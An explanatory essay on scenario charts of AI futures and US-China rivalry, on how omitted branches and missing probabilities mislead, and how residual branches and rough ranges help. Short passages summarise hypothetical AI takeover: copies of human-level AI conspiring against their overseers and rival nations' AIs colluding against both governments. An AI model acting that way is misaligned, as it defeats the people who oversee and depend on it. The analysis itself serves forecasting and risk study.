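# Scenario charts without probabilities: how incomplete branches mislead, and how to attach rough ranges

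## What a scenario chart shows and what it leaves out

A scenario chart is a diagram of several possible futures, drawn as a branching tree, a grid or a plain set of labelled outcomes. Planners in business, defence and government have used such charts for decades, and writers on artificial intelligence now use them to show how advanced AI might change relations between states, depending on who builds it first and how rivals respond. Many of these charts give no probabilities, and many omit some of the ways events could go.

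*Trajectories to 2036*, a web post from October 2022, contains a flowchart of how competition between the United States and China might play out around the arrival of human-level AI, meaning AI that can do most jobs about as well as people. Its author left out probabilities on purpose, partly because there was no rigorous way to quantify them. A "more fundamental issue" was that the chart does not show every branch, so the probabilities of its branches would not sum to one. If readers found the framework useful, the author would try to add "at least some rough probability ranges", each with a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number.

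The remark about summing is a little odd if read literally, because the branches in this chart have no numbers to sum. The author presumably meant that honestly estimated probabilities for the branches would sum to less than one, because some of the probability belongs to futures missing from the chart. Stating this precisely requires a few terms, most of which safety engineers settled on long ago.

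### A small tree with numbers

The following definitions slightly simplify the wording in *Event Trees* (2019), a chapter of the risk manual of the Bureau of Reclamation, the US agency that manages many federal dams. A node is a point in a chart where the future can go more than one way, and a branch is one of those ways. A path is a run of branches from the start of the chart to one final outcome, called an end state.

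For example, a tree might have two levels. The first node splits on how many countries have human-level AI at the end of 2035, and the nodes after it split on what happens during 2036. The numbers below are made up solely to show the arithmetic.

| End of 2035 | During 2036 | Probability of the path |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one country has it (0.30) | War over AI (0.10) | 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03 |
| Exactly one country has it (0.30) | A treaty to share it, and no war (0.20) | 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06 |
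| Exactly one country has it (0.30) | Anything else (0.70) | 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21 |
| Exactly two countries have it (0.20) | War over AI (0.20) | 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04 |
| Exactly two countries have it (0.20) | A treaty to share it, and no war (0.30) | 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06 |
| Exactly two countries have it (0.20) | Anything else (0.50) | 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10 |
| Anything else (0.50) | No further branches | 0.50 |
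| | **All end states** | **1.00** |

The branches at each node are mutually exclusive, meaning no two of them can both happen. The treaty branch includes the words "and no war" because a single year could contain both a treaty and a war, and would otherwise be counted twice. The branches are also exhaustive, meaning at least one of them must happen. The residual branch, "anything else", ensures this. At the starting node, it covers worlds in which nobody has human-level AI by then and worlds in which three or more countries do. Exactly one branch at each node therefore happens, so the probabilities sum to one. At the starting node, 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.50 = 1. After "exactly one country", 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.70 = 1.

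The numbers at the second level are conditional probabilities. A conditional probability is the probability of a branch given that the chart has reached its node. So the 0.10 in the top row is the chance of war in a world where exactly one country has human-level AI, and it says nothing yet about how likely that world is. To get the chance of the whole path, one multiplies:

P(one country and war) = P(one country) × P(war, given one country) = 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03.

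This is the product rule, and it works for a path of any length, but people find it hard to follow. The Bureau of Reclamation's manual uses the example of water eroding a dam from inside, which it breaks into steps: a flaw exists, erosion starts, it continues, it progresses, nobody manages to stop it, the dam breaches. An engineer who estimates whether erosion continues has to assume that the flaw exists and that erosion has started, even if both are very improbable. Likewise, someone who thinks human-level AI by 2035 is far-fetched must still answer the question about war as if it had arrived. If they lower their estimate for war because the AI seems far-fetched, they count that doubt twice in the product.

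The probabilities of separate paths add. War appears at the end of two paths in the table, and since no future can follow both, the chance of reaching one or the other is 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.07. This excludes a war in 2036 in a world without human-level AI, which falls somewhere inside the undivided 0.50. The same rule explains why the right-hand column must sum to one. If a starting branch has probability p, the paths through it have probabilities p × q₁, p × q₂ and so on, where the q's are the conditional probabilities at the next node. The q's sum to one, so the probabilities of these paths sum to p, and the p's of all the starting branches sum to one. The same argument holds for any number of levels.

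*Trajectories to 2036* warns that a scenario chart can hide how much probability it leaves out. If the three "anything else" branches are removed from the tree, the four remaining end states have a total probability of 0.19. The other 0.81 still exists but no longer appears on the diagram. The tree's made-up numbers let readers see how much is missing, which they couldn't do on a chart without numbers.

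Chart-makers are often tempted to drop branches where nothing dramatic happens, but these can account for most of the expected harm. The Bureau of Reclamation's example tree begins with two flood levels, at 90% and 10%. In the likelier flood, the dam fails in one way with probability 0.2%, fails in another with 0.1% and holds with 99.7%. Each of those outcomes then divides 60–40 according to how exposed people are, so one path to disaster has a probability of 0.9 × 0.002 × 0.6, or 0.108%. Multiplying the probability of each end state by its deaths and adding the results gives an expected loss of about 0.28 lives. Roughly 85% of that comes from paths where the rarer flood occurs and the dam holds, because a big flood kills a few people even when the dam doesn't fail.

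### What a residual branch is worth

In the years after the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 US assessment of reactor accidents, nuclear engineers argued about whether such an analysis could be complete. Critics objected that a finite analysis can't cover an infinite list of possible accidents, so the accidents to fear are the ones nobody thought of. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, granted that the critics had a point. They defined a risk as a list of triplets, each made up of a scenario, its probability and its consequence. They answered the critics by adding a category called "other" for every scenario not listed elsewhere, which makes the list logically complete.

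They conceded that this looks like a trick, but argued that it turns a worry into the answerable question of what probability to give the "other" category. There is always at least one piece of evidence to start from, which is that no scenario of the "other" kind has happened so far, because it would then be on the list.

The strength of that evidence depends on how much history there is. If a fleet of reactors has run for many years without an unlisted accident, an engineer can infer something about the chance of one next year. The arrival of human-level AI has no comparable history, so the absence of surprises to date is much weaker evidence about how large the residual branch on an AI chart should be. Drawing the branch still seems worthwhile, though most of the work remains to be done afterward.

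Kaplan and Garrick also explained what a probability can mean for an event that happens once or not at all, like those on every chart of this kind. They used "frequency" for the outcome of repeated trials and "probability" for a degree of belief. To define the scale, they imagined a blindfolded draw from a basket of coupons numbered from 1 to 1,000. A probability of 0.632 is the confidence a person has that the coupon drawn will be numbered 632 or lower. Someone who gives war a probability of 0.10 is reporting as much confidence in war as in drawing one of the first hundred coupons. This definition works for a single year such as 2036 because it doesn't require repeated trials, but it doesn't establish whether such reports deserve any trust.

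### Event trees and fault trees

The small tree above is an event tree, which runs forward from an opening situation to its outcomes. In a fault tree, the analyst picks one failure and works back to everything that could have caused it. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), a manual for US nuclear regulators, associates forward analysis with the question "What happens if--?" and compares backward analysis to Sherlock Holmes reconstructing a crime. Its examples of failures to work back from include a car that does not start when the driver turns the key.

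The journal article *Fault Trees vs. Event Trees in Reliability Analysis* (1984) distinguishes fault trees from event trees because people often confuse them. An event tree shows sequences of events linked by conditional probabilities, whereas a fault tree shows relationships among events. In a fault tree, the causes below a failure usually meet at an "OR" gate, a symbol meaning that any one of them is enough. For example, a flat battery or an empty tank would stop a car. Both can happen on the same morning, so these causes are not mutually exclusive, and their probabilities need not sum to one. If each has a 10% chance and neither affects the other, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%, slightly less than the 20% you get by adding them.

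An "AND" gate means that every cause below it must occur for the event above it to happen. Vesely and colleagues give the example of two amplifiers wired side by side so that either can do the job, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is one in a million. Adding the two probabilities instead gives two in a thousand, which is 2,000 times too high. An analyst therefore has to know how the causes combine as well as how likely each one is.

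Reactor analysts use event trees and fault trees together. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Event tree* definition describes a tree that starts with an initiating event and follows the success or failure of each safety system until the plant either recovers or suffers core damage. Each "fails" branch needs a probability, which a fault tree can supply. The commission's *Fault tree* entry describes how an analyst works down from a system failure to parts or operator actions with known failure rates.

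Charts of AI and world politics are mostly event trees, or simplified versions of them, and have no such data to support them. Research on how people handle incomplete diagrams has used both fault trees and forward-looking scenarios, but a result about one does not necessarily apply to the other. Someone estimating what share of breakdowns comes from the battery is dividing up failures that have already occurred, while someone forecasting a war is judging an event that may never happen.

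### A missing branch and a missing number

Missing branches and missing numbers are separate defects in a chart. Vesely and colleagues warned about both. The faults on a fault tree are "not exhaustive", because they include only those the analyst finds most credible. The tree is also "not in itself a quantitative model", although analysts often add numbers to it.

A grid shows every combination of the answers it uses. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman (2026) pose three questions with two answers each: whether AI progress accelerates toward superintelligence or plateaus, whether breakthroughs are easy or hard to copy, and whether China is really racing for the frontier. This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 worlds, all of which appear on the grid before anyone assigns them probabilities. But a grid can still leave out outcomes if its answers don't cover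 every possibility. Steady progress that neither takes off nor stops has no obvious cell here. The OECD's *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026) includes it by dividing the same question into four answers, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates.

A set of branches can also be incomplete when it has probabilities attached. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs surveys of expert forecasts, asked its panel what percentage of panelists would pick "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best match for AI progress by the end of 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objects that even the "slow" scenario describes something at or near artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work. If that reading is right, a panelist who expected much less had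 no suitable option. The answers could still add up to 100%, because the question asked for the *best* match among three, so a total of 100% doesn't prove that the options cover every possible outcome.

*Trajectories to 2036* omits branches and gives no probabilities. The Bureau of Reclamation's example tree includes both, though the bureau's manual acknowledges that analysts in practice leave out events with a negligible effect to keep a tree small. They must then adjust the check that branch probabilities sum to one and make sure the omitted events really are negligible.

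Branches can also overlap, and adding a residual branch does not fix this. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* describes its five narratives as "not mutually exclusive", because the real future will contain elements of each and could pass from one into another. That design is sensible for testing policies, but it means that correct probabilities for the five could add up to more than one. *Trajectories to 2036* also notes an overlap, between the nodes for a Chinese or American strike and the node for a major global conflict. Anyone assigning probabilities to that chart would first have to redraw the boundaries.

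The reason that the author called more fundamental, missing branches, is in one respect easier to address. Writing "anything else" at every node adds them in a few seconds, at least on paper. The other reason, the lack of a rigorous way to quantify the branches, still remains and applies to the new ones too. A residual branch without a number is close to empty, since every reader already knew that something else might happen. Readers would want to know whether "anything else" means 5% or 60%.

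Whether a chart with missing branches and no probabilities does harm depends as much on the reader as on the chart. A reader may treat it as a prompt for thought and come away no worse informed, or may be misled into believing that the futures it shows are the likely ones. Rough ranges would not obviously prevent this, because the people supplying them may have no good way to estimate them.

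## How AI scenario charts are built, with examples

Most charts of AI futures are built in one of three ways. A branching tree follows events in order and splits wherever they could go differently. A grid has a cell for each combination of answers to a few questions. Morphological analysis, a technique from strategic planning, starts with a longer table of factors, forms every combination of their possible states, and then discards nearly all of them. All three leave out some possible futures, but at different steps, and anyone adding probabilities later has to know which step to go back to.

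### A branching tree

*Trajectories to 2036* starts from "AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined", an essay by Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk. In Karnofsky's story, developers build human-level AI by 2036 and run up to hundreds of millions of copies of it, which conspire against their human overseers. *Trajectories to 2036* describes this story as hard to think about without asking which countries control the copies, so its chart adds two states, the United States and China. It assumes, for simplicity, that the United States has a durable lead in chips and AI research, and that each government would see the other's sole possession of human-level AI as a nearly existential threat.

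The three trajectories that the post works through in detail all begin with China threatening the United States at some point before 2036, for example with a strike on its AI facilities, and the United States ignoring the threat. The path then depends on what China does.

- If China backs down and makes no attempt to steal the technology, the United States leads unchallenged. It can deploy its AI quickly with basic safety measures, delay for more careful work on alignment (getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intended), or invite China to share it. The AI may turn out to be aligned. If it doesn't, the copies may turn on people together, or fight among themselves with people as the collateral damage.
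- If China avoids open attack but covertly acquires the technology, it reaches parity. Both countries then deploy human-level AI. The author calls this the "Two Clan World", a clan being all the copies that one country runs.
- If China attacks, with missiles or a large cyber offensive, a general war follows. The winner may go on to deploy human-level AI. The war may instead wear down the American lead until both countries have it, which leads to the Two Clan World again. Or nobody wins, and neither side has human-level AI when the chart's time runs out.

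On another path, the two countries cooperate. The author calls this an "AI condominium" and compares it to the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. The United States might offer it from a position of strength, or both sides might agree to it after an AI accident or a major war. The author thinks careful alignment work has its best chance on this path, because there may be neither time nor money for it on the competitive ones.

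This is strictly a flowchart rather than a tree, because some of its paths merge. In a tree, only one path leads to each end state, but here China can arrive in the Two Clan World by theft or by war. Merging paths saves space but makes it harder to add probabilities, because what happens next may depend on the route taken. The author has a weak intuition that the two countries' AIs would probably differ in design after a war, but may or may not differ after a quiet theft. The more alike the AIs are, the more the author worries that they might collude against both governments. The chance of collusion could therefore differ between the two routes, which a single probability for the merged box can't show.

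The author acknowledges many gaps in the chart. It could equally show China ahead, or the two countries tied from the start. To keep it readable, it omits any route from parity to cooperation or to careful alignment. It places events in roughly 2035 to 2037, from just before human-level AI is deployed until about a year afterwards, though real events might take much longer. A debt crisis in China or a nuclear event over Ukraine could change relations between the two countries well before then. Human-level AI might also arrive so gradually that neither government has a clear moment to step in.

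The largest gap is probably the chance that the trigger event doesn't happen before the chart ends in 2037, which the author mentions only in a footnote. In October 2022, the median forecast for "general AI" on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2057. The author thought this was closer to the chart's trigger event than the site's weaker version, which had a median of 2042. By the 2057 forecast, more than half of the probability lay outside the chart. Such forecasts change a lot, but whatever the current one is, a range on any branch of this chart is conditional on the trigger event, so readers also need the probability of that event.

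Another problem is that the chart's strike nodes overlap with its "Major (global) conflict" node. The author describes the major conflict as something like a world war, which would keep the losing side, or both sides, from going much further with human-level AI before the chart ends. A Chinese missile strike that starts such a war therefore belongs to two nodes. One fix is to ask first whether either country strikes the other's AI facilities, and then whether there is a war on that scale. Every future then fits exactly one of four branches: a strike alone, a strike and a world war, a world war without such a strike, or neither.

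A scenario tree can also have very few branches. In *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues (2025) tell one detailed story with two endings, a "slowdown" and a "race". They aimed for predictive accuracy, and accepted that being concrete meant depicting one of many possible futures. When they published it, 2027 was their most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), but their median estimates were somewhat later. The most likely of many years can still be unlikely, so even a chart meant as a prediction may cover only a small part of the probability.

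### Grids

Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, and Tal Feldman published their grid in the magazine *Foreign Affairs* in early 2026. They define superintelligence as AI that far outpaces humans and can improve itself. The alternative is "bounded and jagged" AI, which is impressive in some areas but eventually hits limits. They describe what American policy should look like in each of the eight worlds.

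| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | What the world looks like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Something between an arms race and a space race |
| Two | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | The United States alone at the frontier |
| Three | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | All-out proliferation |
| Four | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | A brief American lead |
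| Five | Bounded | Hard | Racing | A grinding innovation race |
| Six | Bounded | Hard | Not racing | A comfortable American lead |
| Seven | Bounded | Easy | Racing | A race to spread AI systems abroad |
| Eight | Bounded | Easy | Not racing | AI much like earlier technologies |

The grid's eight worlds cover every possibility only if each question has just two answers. Sullivan and Feldman acknowledge that China may take a middle path, and that catching up may be only somewhat hard. Adding a middle answer to each question would give 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 cells, 19 of them with at least one middle answer. If the middle answers are the likely ones, most of the probability belongs to those 19 cells, which the eight-world grid leaves out. A forecaster using that grid would have to assign every middling future to one of the eight worlds, and two forecasters could assign the same future differently.

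The grid also merges futures that differ on questions it leaves out. Sullivan and Feldman say that if superintelligence comes within reach, the grid might need a new question about whether it is beneficial or dangerous. The endings of *Trajectories to 2036* depend on that question, but the present grid puts both answers in the same cell. Each cell describes a situation in which a government has to act, and many outcomes are still possible within it. In World One alone, Sullivan and Feldman consider an agreement between the two countries to hold back, an American breakthrough and a Chinese one. Estimating the probability of a war from this grid would require adding another node to each of the eight cells.

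The answers also affect each other. Sullivan and Feldman expect China's choice to depend partly on how Beijing judges the pace of progress and the difficulty of catching up, and they think China would probably start racing "overnight" if the United States reached superintelligence. So it isn't safe to estimate three probabilities separately and multiply them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that superintelligence has a probability of 0.4, that catching up is hard with probability 0.5 in those worlds, and that China races with probability 0.5 overall. Multiplying these gives World One a probability of 0.10. But if China races with probability 0.9 when superintelligence is coming and hard to copy, World One's probability is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.18. Filling in a grid of eight cells that sum to one generally takes seven separate estimates, and three are enough only if the questions are independent.

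Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, built a grid with two rows and four columns for RAND, an American research organisation. They drafted scenarios from the literature and revised them after 26 interviews, mostly with AI experts. One side of the grid is how centralised AGI development is. The other is who gains from it, and it has four answers because the experts disliked a plain choice between the United States "winning" and "losing". Here are the eight scenarios with the grid turned on its side:

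| Outcome of AGI development | Several actors race closely | One actor leads |
|---|---|---|
| Empowers the United States | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
| Empowers US adversaries | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage |
| Disempowers both | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| Is halted | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

The four outcomes don't give every possibility its own cell. Pavel and colleagues note that AGI might strengthen both the United States and its adversaries relative to the rest of the world, but they folded this case into the first two outcomes because such gains tend to favour one side. This is reasonable if the only interest is in who comes out ahead. For a government in Europe or Africa, though, a world with two much stronger great powers could be very different from a world with one. The chart also has no cell for AGI that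 arrives and leaves the balance of power about where it was. Nor does it have one for AGI that proves technically out of reach, since Pavel and colleagues assume that AGI is possible and will be transformative.

Each cell of this grid covers more futures than the story inside it, though a reader could easily confuse the two. The top-left cell requires only that several actors race and that the United States gains. In the story Pavel and colleagues tell there, defensive military uses of AGI also keep pace with offensive ones, American and European regulators agree on a joint approach, and chip restrictions hold back China and Russia. Each added detail makes the story less probable than the cell. "Mushroom Cloud Computing" is a story about war, but its cell also includes futures in which a leading developer stops for other reasons. Someone who asks an expert for the probability of "scenario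 8" should say whether they mean the cell or the story, because the answers could be far apart.

Pavel and colleagues say they chose the eight futures for their high impact, including some that are improbable, and they don't claim that the set is comprehensive. They also say that their two axes are not fully independent. Cheaper training, for example, would bring in more developers and make it harder for any one country to dominate.

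### Tables of factors

A grid stops being practical after three or four questions. With nine yes-or-no questions, it would have 2⁹ = 512 cells, too many scenarios to read. In morphological analysis, the planner lists the factors, gives each a few possible states, and forms all the combinations. The planner then checks small groups of factors for states that don't go together. Ruling out one pair of states removes every combination that contains it, so a few rules can shorten the list considerably.

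*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, presents five scenarios, each with two endings, that came out of a process like this. According to the published methodology, the Centre's staff listed 25 factors that could change major policy decisions and kept nine. They judged most of the others to be mainly causes of the nine, like a global recession, or mainly effects, like job losses. Each of the nine is a statement that is either true or false. One is that AI can speed up the whole process of AI research at least threefold. Another is that at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, China and the EU, have made a binding agreement to restrict the most advanced models.

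The centre gives four examples of combinations it struck out. Applying them in turn to the 512 gives the following counts.

| Combination removed | Combinations left |
|---|---|
| (none yet) | 512 |
| No automated AI research, and no reliable method of aligning very capable AI | 384 |
| A US–China AI arms race, but no automated AI research | 320 |
| One developer at least a year ahead of all others, the US less than a year ahead of China, and no international agreement | 280 |
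| Powerful models that anyone can download, but no large-scale misuse | 210 |

These rules exist for different reasons. The centre discarded combinations it considered "inconsistent, implausible, or irrelevant", but only inconsistent combinations have a probability of zero. It removed the combination of downloadable models and no misuse, which it did not think unlikely, because misuse matters more to policymakers and the number of scenarios had to stay manageable. That is a sensible way to choose scenarios for a minister to read, but it leaves out a future the centre considers plausible, and readers can't tell from the remaining scenarios how probable that future is.

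The top rule is odder. It removes the combination of no automated AI research and no reliable alignment method, because the centre argues that alignment matters less if AI never automates AI research. But that combination describes the world of 2024, when the project began, so taken literally, the rule excludes any future in which those two things stay as they were. The centre presumably meant only that alignment could be ignored in such futures, since one of its final scenarios, "Plateau", looks like one of them.

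Two of the rules don't match the centre's own definitions. In the rule on downloadable models, the code for the excluded pair refers to weak safeguards, so it would delete the misuse futures that the centre wanted to keep, though the count is 210 either way. The centre defines a narrow American lead as less than a year over China, but explains the rule about front-runners as if the lead were at least a year. By the definitions, an American developer can't be a year ahead of everyone and less than a year ahead of China, so the excluded combination can only describe a front-runner from outside the United States, most obviously a Chinese one. This was probably a slip, but it removes a Chinese runaway lead without an international agreement. *Trajectories to 2036* also concedes China in front as its first gap.

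The centre's staff used judgement to get from 210 combinations to five scenarios. They grouped the remaining combinations into about ten storylines, a number they thought readers could handle, and asked which ones policymakers most needed to see. A group of 20 experts then commented on the drafts. For example, the staff had assumed that an AI arms race would end in acute conflict, but some feedback suggested a long standoff, so the "Arms Race" scenario now includes both endings.

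The endings are small trees attached to the result of the morphological analysis. In "Plateau", the ending depends on one very large training run in 2027. If the run delivers only modest gains, investors lose confidence and AI becomes a cheap, widely available tool. If it succeeds, rivals copy it, hackers remove the safeguards from a downloadable version, and a wave of cyberattacks follows. These two endings don't cover every possibility, since the run could disappoint investors and hackers could still do serious damage with older models.

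The finished study shows readers two dimensions instead of nine factors. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), which presents a version of the same scenarios, places them on a diagram whose axes are the speed of AI progress and how concentrated its development is. It says that these dimensions "are not precisely defined" and that each scenario's placement is approximate. A forecaster who put a probability on "fast and concentrated" would be estimating something much vaguer than any of the 512 combinations of factors.

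The UK Government Office for Science used a similar method with fewer factors. For its original 2023 set, it chose five uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes, which makes 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Checking every pair of outcomes for consistency left 13. Experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative. This vote on usefulness removed eight coherent scenarios, and there is no reason to think they were the eight least likely.

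The June 2026 update has six uncertainties, each scored from 1 to 5. In "Slow Burn", the mildest of its five scenarios, AI capability, adoption and job displacement each score 1, security scores 4, and access to AI and global cooperation each score 3. Six five-point scales allow 5⁶ = 15,625 profiles. Many are nearly identical and many make no sense, but five scenarios are still a small sample of the rest. The capability scale also leaves out futures in which progress halts almost immediately, because even a score of 1 means AI "substantially more capable" than that of 2026.

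The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, avoids the multiplication by asking only about the pace of AI progress up to 2030. Each of its four scenarios has two variants, such as "Forgetful AI" and "Digital-Only AI" for the scenario in which progress continues. One scenario is a halt in progress, but the OECD used information available up to October 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since then. Progress can no longer halt at the level of late 2025, though it could still halt later. The branches of a chart with dates go out of date one by one, and any probabilities attached to them then have to be revised.

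Even on a single scale, the same future can fit two different scenarios. The OECD gives the example of AI that advances rapidly until 2027 and then plateaus. Progress has stalled if the chart measures its speed at the end of the decade, but the result may look more like the scenario in which progress continued if the chart measures what AI can do in 2030. To avoid this ambiguity, a chart has to specify both the date and whether speed or level decides the label.

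### Named worlds

Some charts are little more than a set of memorable labels. Aaronson and Barak borrowed the format of *Five Worlds of AI* from their own field, theoretical computer science. In 1995, Russell Impagliazzo described five possible worlds, each corresponding to a different answer to open mathematical questions about how hard certain problems are. His worlds were mutually exclusive because the underlying conjectures were. Aaronson and Barak point out that their own worlds are not mutually exclusive, since the effects of AI depend on laws and social choices as well as on mathematics.

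In "AI-Fizzle", AI progress stalls fairly soon. In "Futurama", AI brings a revolution comparable to the industrial one, and people are mostly better off. "AI-Dystopia" has much the same technology, but with mass surveillance and the gains going to a tiny elite. In "Singularia" and "Paperclipalypse", AI becomes something like a new species, which is benevolent in the first and causes human extinction in the second. Aaronson and Barak concentrate on extreme cases and don't try to be exhaustive. They say the future could mix these worlds, move from one to another, or match none of them. They don't assign probabilities, though people have since opened prediction markets on the five worlds.

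Readers almost immediately named worlds they thought were missing. In the comments, the physicist John Preskill asked where to find the world in which "we all become cyborgs". Aaronson replied that it was probably part of Singularia, AI-Dystopia or Futurama, depending on whether you see cyborg life as heaven, hell or neither. Another commenter saw no place for a world that changes quickly and dramatically, with such a mix of good and bad that people would disagree about whether it was an improvement.

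These cases are hard to classify because of how the five worlds are defined, so adding a sixth called "anything else" would not settle them. Aaronson and Barak note that some people might call a future Futurama while others call the same future AI-Dystopia. Isaac Grosof, a commenter, would call a future Singularia if it contained beings with joyful and fulfilling lives, even if none of them were human. A universe full of happy AIs and no people would then be Singularia to Grosof but Paperclipalypse to Aaronson and Barak. Two forecasters could therefore agree on every fact about the future and still give these worlds different probabilities. To prevent that, the boundaries between worlds have to depend on something people can check, such as whether humans survive or whether the income of the poorest half has risen.

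### What the charts say about likelihood

The OECD says it does not assign probabilities to its scenarios because of the uncertainty. The UK government puts estimates of likelihood outside the scope of its work. The Centre for Future Generations considered adding probabilities but decided against it, for reasons the next section discusses. It does use numbers within its scenarios, and assumes that the computing power of the largest training run initially grows by a factor of 2.5 a year in "Plateau" and 3.5 in "Take-off".

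Even without probabilities, scenario reports can contain hints about likelihood. The OECD reports that the experts it consulted described levels of AI performance in 2030 that matched its two middle scenarios, which roughly ranks the four, though all of the experts thought a wide range plausible. In its key findings, the UK government expects a few companies to keep dominating the most advanced AI. In "Open Frontier", one of its five scenarios, many companies and countries compete there, so by the government's own account it must be one of the less likely.

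*Trajectories to 2036* does something similar in words. It calls the path on which the United States gets human-level AI without a fight a "high-probability case", and gives careful alignment a "low probability" after China reaches parity. A reader can't tell whether "high" means 80%, or only 30% but more likely than any other path, or whether it allows for the chance that human-level AI doesn't arrive by 2036. Rough ranges for these two judgements would commit the author to little more than the words already do, and would make the judgements much easier to argue with.

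Sullivan and Feldman go further than the others in asking for probabilities. They want officials to choose the world they consider most likely as a base case, and intelligence agencies to watch for signs of movement and "update the odds of each future", but they don't supply any starting odds. The appliedAI Institute's *AI Scenarios for Europe*, a set of three-year projections, is an exception to the general pattern because it has a chapter on drivers and probabilities. The institute invites readers to comment on its assessments.

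None of the seven main charts in this section has a residual branch. For each chart, the table gives one example of a future that has no branch of its own.

| Chart | Construction | End states | Mutually exclusive? | Residual branch | Statement on likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trajectories to 2036* | Branching tree with merging paths | Aligned AI, several kinds of AI takeover, or a war nobody wins | No, the conflict nodes overlap | None (missing: China ahead) | No numbers; the author offers to try rough ranges |
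| Sullivan and Feldman | Grid, 2 × 2 × 2 | 8 worlds | Yes at any one time, if middling cases are rounded | None (missing: a partial Chinese effort) | No numbers; officials should pick a base case and update the odds |
| Pavel and colleagues | Grid, 2 × 4 | 8 scenarios | Mostly; gains for both sides have to be assigned to one | None (missing: an unchanged balance of power) | Chosen for impact rather than probability |
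| Centre for Future Generations | Nine true-or-false factors, then grouping by judgement | 5 scenarios, 10 endings | The 512 combinations are; the finished scenarios have loose boundaries | None (missing: downloadable models without misuse) | Considered and rejected |
| UK government | Six factors on five-point scales | 5 scenarios | No, as the report itself states | None (missing: an immediate halt in progress) | Outside the scope |
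| OECD | One question with four answers | 4 scenarios, 8 variants | Not over time | None (missing: a surge followed by a plateau) | No probabilities; experts' expectations matched the middle two |
| Aaronson and Barak | Named worlds | 5 worlds | No, one future can fit two labels | None (missing: a fast change that is both good and bad) | No attempt to assign probabilities |

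## The case for leaving probabilities off, and the replies

Scenario planners usually leave probabilities off, and the Centre for Future Generations decided to do the same for its AI scenarios. The arguments for leaving them off predate AI charts and come from nuclear strategy and the oil business. Planners have disagreed about them for decades.

### From nuclear war to the price of oil

Herman Kahn and his colleagues at RAND began using scenarios for planning in the 1950s. According to *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (Millett, 2009), Kahn laid out several routes to a nuclear war with the Soviet Union to convince the US Air Force that different sequences of events could end very differently. Each was a hypothetical story, rather like a film synopsis, and Kahn didn't need probabilities because he wasn't forecasting.

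*The Use of Scenarios*, published by Hudson Institute, the think tank that Kahn founded, briefly defends the method. It argues that scenarios draw attention to a wider range of possibilities and make analysts work through details they could avoid in an abstract discussion. To critics who complained that scenarios could be so far from reality as to mislead people, it replies that a scenario is not a predictive device, and that critics can't be sure what is unrealistic about a future nobody has seen. It also concedes that scenarios may do "little or nothing for the possibilities they do not focus on", which matters a good deal for a chart with missing branches.

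Two corporate planners, Ian Wilson of General Electric and Pierre Wack of Royal Dutch Shell, approached Kahn about using scenarios in business. Wilson's team finished first, describing four futures for the American consumer market by 1980 and assigning them intuitive probabilities. Wack's team described two futures for international oil to 2000, without probabilities. Wilson later joined the consultants at SRI International, worked closely with Shell's planners and stopped assigning probabilities. Peter Schwartz, who had learned the method at both places, brought Wack's version to a much larger audience in the 1990s. The custom of leaving probabilities off therefore spread partly through a small circle of colleagues, and nothing in Millett's history suggests that General Electric's numbers had failed.

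Shell had been planning with a system that looked six years ahead and assumed that existing trends would continue. In *Scenarios* (1985), Wack argued that such forecasts are dangerous because they are usually right, so managers still rely on them when the world changes. In the summer of 1981, for example, the median prediction of five prominent forecasters was that the US economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%. Shell's planners came to regard forecasts as "a dangerous substitute for real thinking" in uncertain times.

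In September 1972, Wack's team showed Shell's top managers six scenarios in two families. In the A family, the oil supply was disrupted in 1975 and prices rose substantially. In the B family, there was somehow enough oil. The real disruption came in the autumn of 1973, earlier than in the scenarios. Planners have cited the episode as a success for the method ever since.

In his own account, Wack is less hostile to probabilities than his reputation suggests. He wrote that the A family had emerged as the most likely outcome. He also used probabilities to discredit one of the B scenarios, which he called "three miracles". Shell's exploration staff gave each oil province a 30% chance of yielding the reserves the scenario needed, and all of them had to succeed. If there were three provinces and their chances were independent, the chance of all three succeeding would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about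 3%. Shell then asked its main operating companies to test their strategies against two A scenarios, with one B scenario as a check. It kept probabilities off the finished scenarios, but its planners clearly had views about which were likely and wanted managers to adopt them.

### False precision

A figure like 20% looks as if somebody measured it. One of Wack's associates remembered him calling probability analysis "an enemy to thinking". The practitioners Millett surveys worry that numbers make a plausible story look like a prediction and distract managers from its logic. *Using Scenario Planning to Reshape Strategy*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, similarly treats precise probabilities as impossible in turbulent conditions.

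Wright and Goodwin (2009), in *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability*, give a more technical version of this argument. Weather forecasters soon learn whether each forecast was right, so they can become well calibrated, meaning that events they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time. Someone who estimates the chance of a unique or very rare event gets no such feedback, and nobody can check their calibration, so any bias in the estimates goes unnoticed.

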